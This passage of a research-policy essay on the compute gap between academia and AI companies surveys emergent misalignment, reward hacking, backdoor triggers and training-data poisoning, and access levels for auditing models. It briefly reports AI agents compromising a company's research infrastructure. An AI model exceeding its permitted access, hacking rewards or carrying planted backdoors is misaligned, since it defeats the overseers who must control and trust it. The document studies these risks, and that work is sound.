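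Researchers also disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a villainous persona that the model learned in pre-training, and some groups have found features that seem to represent it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler account, in which the model extends its bad behaviour to whatever resembles its training data. They measured how close each test question lay to the average training example in the original model's activations. The closer the question was, the more often the fine-tuned model gave an evil answer. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

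The disagreement is unresolved, but it shows why cheap experiments are valuable. Betley and colleagues had relied mainly on eight questions they picked after seeing the results. On those, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Outside groups could check this and the later claims within months because a run costs a few dollars and needs at most a few GPUs.

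### Studying what companies release

Outsiders can study the inner workings only of released models, so companies influence research topics by deciding which models to release. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and research on it became known as BERTology. Besiroglu and colleagues measured the influence of BERT's release by searching NeurIPS papers for BERT and two of its descendants and keeping those that actually used or studied one of them. They found 20 such papers in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021, or 1.4, 1.8 and 2.8 percent of the conference's papers.

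The nearest recent equivalent, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), covers all the sciences. It analysed 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Of the models that scientists have used since 2019, 78 percent were open. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models they used had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models built that year had more. The average model in scientific use was 5.4 times as large as the average new model in 2015, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average one in use.

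These numbers cover biologists who sort images as well as AI researchers, and 62 percent of the use involved vision models. Many scientists don't need a large model. Trišović and colleagues think cost and technical difficulty are also plausible reasons for using smaller ones. They find that papers using larger models attract more citations, about 1.2 times as many for each tenfold increase in size. Well-funded groups can afford larger models and also tend to attract more citations, so the correlation doesn't show that a larger model makes a paper better.

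The most popular open models used to be American. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese models overtook them in the summer of 2025 on a mix of measures that includes downloads and the number of derivative models. The misalignment research reflects this shift. Schreiber and Goldstein used Qwen, as did Rao and colleagues, the steering study, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sets of 4,100 examples. A peculiarity of Qwen's training could therefore be mistaken for a general fact about language models, and testing a second model family guards against that for little money.

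### Which findings hold in larger models?

A result from a model with 8 billion parameters is much more useful if it also applies to one with a trillion. *Position* (2025), which calls for frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, argues that such results usually carry over because models' internal representations become more alike as they grow and their abilities improve smoothly with size.

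Interpretability research offers some evidence that findings from small models can apply to larger ones. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how much a model's active features overlap when a sentence is translated, written in another script or paraphrased. The 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 showed the same pattern as the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design, the overlaps were smaller but ranked in the same order.

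Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved tools directly from one model to another in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. One was a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse requests when researchers add it to the activations and comply when they remove it. To transfer it, the team fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using ordinary, unlabeled prompts. They tested 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. How well a tool worked in the new model depended on whether the prompts used to fit the map covered the relevant kind of text, and a score for this coverage predicted the outcome across more than 16,000 runs.

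A small lab could therefore develop a tool on a small model and apply it to a larger one, but it would still need to run the larger model to fit the map. A model with 72 billion parameters takes 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on two 80-gigabyte cards. The experiments don't include models too large for academic hardware. Some directions also don't transfer. Li and colleagues found no general misalignment direction that worked across different emergently misaligned models.

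Other results change with size. Biderman and colleagues compared how accurately the Pythia models multiplied the numbers that appear most and least often in the training text. With four worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap at the end of training was 12.8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 66.0 for the 2.8-billion model and 75.6 for the 12-billion model. The smallest models could barely multiply, so their accuracy hardly depended on how common a number was. Someone who had studied only models of up to a billion parameters would have concluded that frequency in the training text matters little. The effect appears at a size that four A100s can train in 71 days, so a patient academic group could have found it.

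Emergent misalignment seems to require much larger models, at least in its original form. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen3 model (235 billion). Three others became misaligned once. When fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, the larger ones more severely.

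A lab limited to small models would thus have missed the effect with one dataset and underestimated it with the other. Size may not be the whole reason. Betley and colleagues saw the effect from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, though that model specialises in code. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, even after controlling for size. Only three of the 13 models, which included GPT-4o, had more than 200 billion parameters, so the existence of a threshold is better established than its position.

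Hardware does limit further work on the largest of these models. Even at 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3.1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, slightly more than four 80-gigabyte GPUs hold. The Qwen3 model takes up about 118 gigabytes and would fit on two. GPT-4o, in which the effect first attracted attention, will soon be inaccessible.

Schreiber and Goldstein's most practical result came from saving checkpoints every few steps. In the models that became misaligned, misalignment usually appeared after they had nearly mastered the coding task. Stopping at the last safe checkpoint preserved 93 percent of the skill on average. This did not work for medical advice, where the bad behaviour and the skill developed together. Other groups can test early stopping on a medium-sized model for a few dollars, but confirming that it works where the problem is worst requires a large model.

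Behaviour that develops during reinforcement learning is even harder to study on a small budget. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored, and found that this too could cause broader misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning shows what happens after a model has learned to cheat, but researchers need a reinforcement learning run to see whether and when a model starts to cheat on its own. Such a run can cost thousands of times as much as fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

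## What else keeps outsiders from studying frontier models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their strongest models. A university with a thousand GPUs, like a student with a laptop, can only send those models questions and read the answers. Training methods that save memory don't give outsiders any more access.

### The argument for outside scrutiny

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute divide reduces the testing and criticism that reveal an AI system's limits and risks. Companies now build nearly all the models that take the most compute, and they share less of their work than universities do, so everyone else has less to test. Academics are well placed to do this testing because they don't work for the developer. Universities also reward publication, while a company may withhold a result that harms its reputation or reveals its methods.

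Their example is a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues on the risks of large language models. One of its authors worked at Google and reportedly lost the job over it, although Google said the researcher had resigned. A tenured professor would have risked much less. This is only one case, and it also shows that people inside companies do write such criticism.

The evidence that companies share less comes from a count of published code. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 565 papers from the NeurIPS conference and found 94 that presented a new machine learning model. Code had been released for 69 of them, or 73 percent. The researchers then estimated how the odds of release changed with the share of authors from industry, controlling for the year and the number of authors.

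All-academic teams released their code 81.4 percent of the time, which is odds of about 4.4 to 1 (the chance of release divided by the chance of no release). The estimated odds for all-industry teams were 21.9 percent of that, or slightly below 1 to 1. That means a release rate of about 49 percent, roughly 32 percentage points lower.

That figure is very uncertain because only 25 of the papers came without code, and the model uses them to estimate the effects of industry authorship, team size and four years. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report implies a 95 percent range of about 19 to 80 percent for the all-industry release rate. Companies probably released less code, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to more than 60 percentage points.

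The data also end in 2021 and include only work that companies chose to publish. Models never described in a paper are missing from the sample, so the real difference in openness may be larger. Even with the training code for a large model, an outsider would still need the data, the parameters and the GPUs. The count also measures only how often code was shared, and nobody has shown how many flaws outsiders missed because it was unavailable.

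Companies have their own reasons to look for flaws in their models, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that understands its model's weaknesses can build a more useful product. It can also see how the model performs for its customers, and it has the parameters, the training data and the logs.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example. On 20 July, after discovering that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. An outside researcher could not have discovered the compromise or stopped the training.

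Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough. Customers and regulators find the risks of AI hard to judge, so a safer model may not sell better. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall largely on people who never bought the product. Testing also takes time, and a rival may release first.

OpenAI's account also shows how much the public depends on what a company decides to measure. In August OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model, and GPU time for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. The restrictions changed which models the company trained much more than how much it trained. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but nobody outside the company can check the figures or ask for different ones.

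### Levels of access

How much outsiders can learn about a system depends on the access its developer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes types of access with terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets people send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the inner workings, such as activations or the probability the model gives each possible next token. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

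Other papers define the access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a business that runs another company's model and can see its logs. The table therefore lists the actual access at each level, with examples of what it makes possible.

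| What the outsider gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often does the model give biased or dangerous answers? | Would a hidden trigger change its behaviour? |
| The same, with refusals and filters switched off | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | How does it do it? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little extra training remove the safety behaviour? | What changed inside the model? |
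| Activations and probabilities | Which features are active when the model refuses? | Would the model behave the same with altered parameters? |
| Parameters | Does a finding survive any change the researcher wants to make? | When in training did the behaviour appear? |
| Training data and records | Did the test questions appear in the training text? | What happened that the developer did not record? |

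Researchers who can only send a model prompts and read its answers have difficulty finding behaviour that rarely appears. One example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. A researcher who has the parameters can compute gradients that indicate which changes to a prompt push the model towards the bad behaviour, and so needs to test far fewer triggers.

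*Expanding External Access* reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a warning that black-box tests can "produce misleading results" and offer little help in fixing the flaws they find.

Refusals also make it harder for outsiders to study a model. When a model declines to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model knows the answer. Evaluators who want to measure dangerous knowledge therefore need the developer to provide a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and to switch off the separate filters that screen inputs and outputs.

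Tracing where a model's behaviour came from usually requires its training data. The Pythia team could test what its models had memorised because it had all of their training texts, in training order. For a frontier model, only the developer can run such a test.

Records matter most after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics* reports that when an AI system causes an incident, the investigator with full access is usually the model's owner. Regulators and outside response teams, who have less reason to protect the company, start with only the inputs, outputs and observable behaviour, and need the owner's cooperation to learn more.

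Methods that save GPU memory help only researchers who have the model's parameters, because they have to run or train the model on their own machines. At other levels of access, either the developer does the computing or the work requires very little.

Developers worry that deeper access would help people steal or misuse their models, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats balancing access against these risks as an unsolved problem. One proposed compromise is "de facto white-box" access, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes as the ability to run any process on a model indirectly, without copying its parameters. For example, a researcher could study a model's activations and gradients by sending an analysis program to a sealed environment on the developer's computers and receiving only the results.

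A shared facility already does something similar for open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs large models on its own GPUs. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's activations, so they don't need enough memory to hold the model. This kind of service could let a lab with four GPUs study models the size of DeepSeek-V3.1. But the facility can host only models whose developers release the parameters.

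### Access on the developer's terms

Some developers have given selected researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Besiroglu and colleagues call this structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and controls how people interact with it. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B both had such programmes for researchers in universities, government and civil society. No standard protocol existed when Besiroglu and colleagues wrote in 2024, and they listed questions that a protocol would have to address, including how to stop misuse without preventing thorough research and how to avoid favouring researchers who already have the most resources.

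The largest offer of model access in 2026 lets researchers use a model but not examine its internals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* that OpenAI promised 100,000 academic researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027, starting with 10,000 in the summer. They received GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, its top model at the time, and could each invite up to four collaborators. OpenAI does not train on their data by default. The offer is valuable to a chemist or historian who wants a capable assistant, but a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does can still only ask it questions and read its answers.

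Outsiders' ability to fine-tune frontier models shrank in the same year, when OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service. The obvious alternative, Thinking Machines' service, covers only open-weight models.

Ordinary customers have to follow the company's terms of service, which can forbid the behaviour that a safety test needs. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) collected the experiences of people who do red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Companies' documentation often claimed to support independent research, but did not make clear when a test would break the rules. Enforcement was often lax, at least at OpenAI, but researchers could not count on that. A researcher whose account is closed loses access for their other projects too, and the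 paper argues that this risk may deter many from starting.

In one case, Midjourney banned the account of an artist, Reid Southen, after he showed that its image generator would produce near-copies of film scenes. The paper also found that AI companies had begun to use their terms of service to discourage investigations of copyright in particular. It proposed a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow set rules for reporting what they find.

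A safe harbour would take a company very little computing, and it would help even researchers with no GPUs. It would give testers more protection when they query a model, but they would still see only its outputs.

### What it costs to test an agent

Testing a chatbot used to be cheap because each question took one short answer. Companies now sell agents, which work on a task over many steps, such as searching the web or writing and running code. *EarlyEval* (2026) explains that every step needs at least one call to the model and that one task may take dozens of steps. The cost multiplies across all the tasks in the test.

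Several recent papers report the cost of testing AI agents. *EarlyEval* gives prices for two versions of SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests agents that research a question and write a report. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents problems from AI research, and *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to test how well agents adapt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) adds up the cost of eight tests from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on many kinds of task.

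| Test | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| *DRBench Pro* | 144 research questions, one agent | $30 to $307, before grading |
| *FutureSim* | One simulation with DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.6 Plus | $50 or $150, plus up to $50 for grading |
| SWE-bench Verified (*EarlyEval*) | The whole test, one agent | Several hundred dollars |
| *ResearchGym* | The whole test, one agent | Over $300 in model use, about $360 in GPU time |
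| Eight tests (*Efficient Benchmarking*) | All eight, one agent | About $800 (median) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (*EarlyEval*) | The whole test, most expensive of three models | Over $2,200 |

Agents don't do the same thing every time, so a fair comparison repeats the test, and a study usually covers several agents. At $800 per run, testing ten agents three times would cost $24,000, while one of the fine-tuning runs in the emergent misalignment studies costs a few dollars.

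Making a new test costs money too. *DRBench Pro* spent $1,611 on model use to build its 144 cases, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to map out topics and write the questions and marking criteria. It also ran three commercial research agents on all 720 candidate cases before choosing the final ones. At the rates it reports, those runs would have cost about $2,100.

Safety research has an additional problem, because the behaviour it looks for may be rare. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is

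(1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p, a researcher needs about 3/p runs, or about 3,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research cost $2.13 per case in *DRBench Pro*, so 3,000 cases of similar length would cost about $6,400 and would probably yield only a handful of examples from one agent.

Testing models has not become cheaper overall, even though prices per token have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed about the same, though it had risen to thousands of dollars for some models, and that benchmarking as a whole was getting more expensive. It cites a 2024 team that spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on very long texts. The paper argues that such costs are prohibitive for academics and have led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial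 Analysis, which can afford to test many models.

Costs also affect which systems researchers study. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) investigated whether agents score well on public tests partly because they come across the answers while searching the web. That concern applies to commercial agents, but testing Google's Gemini research agent on 200 questions cost $200, and the team limited its commercial tests to those questions. It did the full analysis on Tongyi DeepResearch, which was easier to control and showed every search it made, and used the commercial agents only to check whether the pattern appeared elsewhere.

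Some teams save money by using subscriptions. For *FutureSim*, researchers ran agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding plans at about $220 a month each. They estimated that the same runs might have cost ten times as much at API prices, the per-token rates for requests sent by a program. A low-budget lab can do the same, but it depends on usage limits that the provider may change, and another group may not be able to repeat the experiment at that price.

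More efficient tests would help with evaluation as memory-efficient optimizers help with training. *EarlyEval* trains a predictor to judge from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three sets of tasks, this cut steps and tokens substantially while keeping the success rates and the ranking of agents almost unchanged. *Efficient Benchmarking* looks for a smaller selection of tasks that can stand in for the whole set. Both methods are much better suited to finding the best agent than to finding rare misbehaviour, since a tester who stops an agent at step 10 can't see what it would have done at step 40.

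### The gap in AI assistance

AI agents have also become research tools, and companies use far more of them than universities can afford. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 the median person in its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, and a tenth of people there used more than $7,000. The agents worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a median of $2,400 a day for October, about four times as much. This is consistent with the growth rate Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

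Over a month with 21 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 per person. The $5,000 in credits that Thinking Machines offers for a research project would last the median OpenAI researcher two days.

But API prices exaggerate the difference. OpenAI doesn't pay list price to use its own models, and an academic with a subscription doesn't pay it either. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the use included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices. An academic who used that much every month would use a little over a quarter as much as the median OpenAI researcher did in October. Few people will use a subscription that heavily, and if use at OpenAI keeps doubling every month, the fraction will soon be much smaller.

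OpenAI's figures also need some caution because they count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain the computers. They measure spending, which is easier to count than results. OpenAI found that its staff were running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but added that its computing capacity had also grown a lot. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

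Agents might help academics more than you would expect from the spending gap. An agent that can set up distributed training or find out why a job crashed does some of the work of the specialist engineers that universities lack. But academics still need GPUs. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, and a lab with four GPUs will reach that point much sooner because it will have more ideas than it can test.

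The cost of tools is also a barrier. Most of the academics in the 2024 hardware survey had no budget for cloud computing, and AI subscriptions add a new expense. Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026) describes a joint statement in October in which the education and research sectors asked to be able to adapt to changes in technology without unnecessary disruption or additional fees. OpenAI's free programme for 100,000 researchers will relieve some of this pressure until the end of 2027, but some of the people best qualified to criticise the company will rely on that programme for their work.

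### Government testers and hired auditors

If academics can't examine frontier models closely, governments might do it for the public. Several have set up institutes that test AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, when few academics get to study a model, and published their findings.

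These institutes have staff whom the developer doesn't pay, and a government can negotiate for a model without refusals or filters more easily than a single professor can. But early access has generally depended on voluntary agreements with companies, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. Institutes also work on their governments' priorities, which tend to be threats to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons. A government is unlikely to have its testers study how a chatbot treats people who write in dialect. An institute may also have to keep its most worrying results secret, and other researchers can't repeat a test that relied on special access.

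Audits are the other substitute. An auditor checks whether a company's claims about its systems are true, and can look at internal records that no academic will see. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended exploring such audits because they expected academia to play a smaller part in scrutiny. They thought auditors could also let academics contribute expertise without joining the development process.

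US law and voluntary agreements are both moving toward outside audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, every year from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, should bring auditors in sooner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors have been chosen.

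An auditor whom the company hires is less independent than a professor. The company can hire someone else next year, and it will usually want to control what becomes public. METR's review of AI-assisted research at Anthropic was not an audit under either scheme, but its heavy redactions illustrate the second problem. Readers have to decide whether to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it against the evidence.

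Audits also answer a narrower question, which is whether a company's conduct matches its promises or a legal standard. Somebody has to write that standard first, and a person writing one in 2024 would probably not have thought to include emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o using only a customer account.

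## How far does publicly funded computing close the gap?

Governments can also give researchers more hardware by paying for shared supercomputers and allocating time on them, usually in GPU-hours. In the Stanford policy brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) argue for more of this spending because building one foundation model can cost as much as running a university for a year.

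### Who can apply, and for how much

The United States has two overlapping programmes. Since 2022, ACCESS has allocated time on supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) for research in every field of science. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which started as a pilot in January 2024, is only for work that involves AI. It also offers computing and services donated by companies.

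Any US researcher or educator, from graduate students upward, can lead an ACCESS project. Successful applicants receive credits, which they exchange for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four sizes of project. The smallest, Explore, offers 400,000 credits for a short overview of the project, and Discover offers 1.5 million for a one-page proposal. Accelerate offers 3 million for a three-page proposal, which a panel reviews. Researchers who need more apply for the fourth size with a proposal of up to ten pages, in a round held every six months.

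Illinois Computes, a support service at the University of Illinois, directs requests for up to 11,250 H100-hours on DeltaAI, one of these machines, to the two smallest project sizes, Explore and Discover. If 11,250 hours is the most a Discover project can get, each H100-hour uses about 133 credits, so an Explore project would provide about 3,000 hours and an Accelerate project about 22,500.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that pre-training Pythia-6.9B takes 6,144 H100-hours. A Discover project would fall just short of the two runs that a controlled comparison needs. ACCESS issues half the credits at the start and half after a progress report, so the first half would run out partway through the first run (ACCESS, *Credit Exchange and Calculator*). An Accelerate project would cover three runs. A machine's operators can refuse to exchange credits for time on it if it is too busy.

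The NAIRR pilot accepts proposals at any time. At least two reviewers assess each one, and a committee then matches the selected projects to machines and may reduce the amount requested (Dahan, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Projects must make their results public. One of the programme's focus areas is the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, so it is open to people who study models as well as people who use them.

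The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two main routes. The Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, is for newcomers and for testing. UKRI staff sort applications into three tiers, partly by how well they support government priorities, and may draw lots within the top two. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered much more computing time, up to 8 million GPU-hours in total. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own application.

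| Route | What the applicant submits | What a project can get | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | A form and an optional page | One machine for up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research | Up to 3 pages | Up to 12 months, amount set case by case | Up to 3 months, plus 1 to 3 weeks of set-up |
| UK Gateway | A form and short answers | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | About a month |
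| UK open access call | A full proposal | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Over 5 weeks from deadline to earliest start |

A Gateway award is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for three months. A typical academic already has about that many GPUs, although the award's GPUs are faster than most.

Switzerland concentrates its public computing on one machine, Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Alps has more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, the type Isambard-AI uses. In late 2023, the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative, which reserved over 10 million GPU-hours on Alps for building open models. In the European Union, researchers apply for computing time to EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and its member states that funds supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland. EuroHPC has separate calls for small tests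 and very large projects, and newer ones for companies that work on AI.

### What large allocations have produced

The largest public allocations let researchers pre-train models from scratch. In 2022, BigScience, an international group of more than a thousand researchers, used the French public supercomputer Jean Zay to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The run used 384 A100 GPUs for about three and a half months, or roughly a million GPU-hours. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, for one of two runs of its 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

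In September 2025, the two Swiss universities and the supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model, meaning they published its parameters, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens.

The formula 6PD gives the number of operations in each run. The table also includes the largest award in the UK's open access call, assuming the roughly 260 trillion operations per second that MegaTrain reached on a GH200.

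| Run or award | FLOP | Time on a typical academic's four A100s | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, first 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 5.5 years | 6,000 |
| BLOOM, about 350 billion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ | 24 years | 1,400 |
| Largest UK open access award | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 88 years | 380 |
| Apertus-70B, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 416 years | 80 |

No memory-saving method would have let a small lab do any of these. But public computing has not kept up with companies either. When BLOOM appeared, the largest publicly documented run was Google's PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven times as much. Apertus used 17 times the compute of BLOOM, and by then the largest known run was 80 times larger still. All 5,448 GPUs of the UK's Isambard-AI, working on nothing else, would need about eleven years to match Grok 4's run at the GH200 speed above. (The nine years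 given earlier for Harvard's much smaller cluster assumed its theoretical peak speed, which real training doesn't reach.)

The British government plans to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Over five years, it would grow by about 82 percent a year, close to the 78 percent that Shu and colleagues estimate for industrial capacity in the US. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing faster, at fivefold a year.

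For research on AI models, matching the frontier may matter less than controlling what a model learns from the start. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two such studies on Isambard-AI. Geodesic Research, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text is full of stories about deceptive AI. They pre-trained models on text with added synthetic news, articles and fiction that showed AI in a good or a bad light. The negative portrayals led to deception and power-seeking, and the positive ones had the opposite effect even when they made up only 0.1 percent of the training text. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic text in its own experiments.

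The other study, by the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much malicious text an attacker would need to plant in the training data to give a model a backdoor. About 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, although the usual assumption was that larger models would need proportionally more. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, pre-training it once would take about 16 months on four A100s, and testing a claim about model size takes many runs.

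Neither experiment could have started from a finished model, so the two are the best evidence that public computing gives independent researchers something that fine-tuning doesn't. However, the Bristol account comes from the university that operates the machine, and a frontier developer was a partner in the second study.

According to the University of Bristol, the company Prima Mente used a million GPU-hours to train a medical model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a million GH200-hours supply about 9.5 × 10²³, fifty times less. The difference may arise because the model uses only a small part of its parameters per token, or because 80 trillion is the number of tokens collected, not the number used in training. A much smaller project to map air pollution needed one computer with eight GPUs for two days, which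 many university labs could have provided.

### How the UK evaluated its programme

The British government paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224 to evaluate the £250 million AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to the contract notice, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, the evaluation was to assess whether the programme had improved access to computing, and whether this had led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

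The first results appeared in November 2026, in a baseline evaluation of the set-up and first months of operation. London Economics surveyed users of the machines, and *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the findings. Researchers from 43 universities had run 414 projects. The vast majority of respondents said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project.

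This shows that users were satisfied, but not how much of their research depended on the programme. People who receive expensive computing for free have good reason to praise it. To measure the programme's effect, the evaluators would have to compare users with similar applicants who were turned down. The lotteries make this comparison possible, since chance decides between some applications of similar quality.

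The evidence on unmet demand is mixed. London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but that demand had begun to look "constrained by system capacity" as start-ups received larger shares. The University of Bristol says that every call for time on Isambard-AI has received more requests than it could grant. Both can be true, because each call has a fixed budget, which can run out while the machine still has idle GPUs. Isambard-AI now has over 4,000 users, with about 1.4 GPUs per user.

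Another consultancy, Technopolis, gave the government estimates of current and future demand, which Salmon reports as 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031. These figures are hard to believe, because even 33 billion hours would keep 3.8 million H100s busy all year, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of current demand. That would be about 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The survey is more useful for its finding that national facilities account for just under a third of academics' compute usage.

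### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about shared machines is the wait, first for an allocation and then in a queue each time a researcher submits a job. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, a note from a British project on research computing, reports that surprisingly few AI researchers use such machines and that many prefer to buy weaker hardware or rent from a cloud provider. The note suggests that they want immediate access, and that most teaching material for AI assumes a computer with only one user. It describes its evidence as anecdotal, and the crowded calls in Bristol suggest stronger demand for shared machines.

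In 2024, ACCESS gave large projects most of the computing time they requested. In the round that closed that September, ACCESS (2024) awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours and 1.6 billion CPU-hours to 90 projects. The average project received 90 percent of its request, and there was room for more. That was two years ago, however, and ACCESS's *Impact* (2026) reports that AI-related project activity rose by 900 percent between the programme's launch and June 2026. Demand is also heavy at the Department of Energy, whose largest supercomputers serve all of science. Its INCITE (2026) programme received 143 proposals for a total of 141 million node-hours, with several GPUs per node, and took four months to review them.

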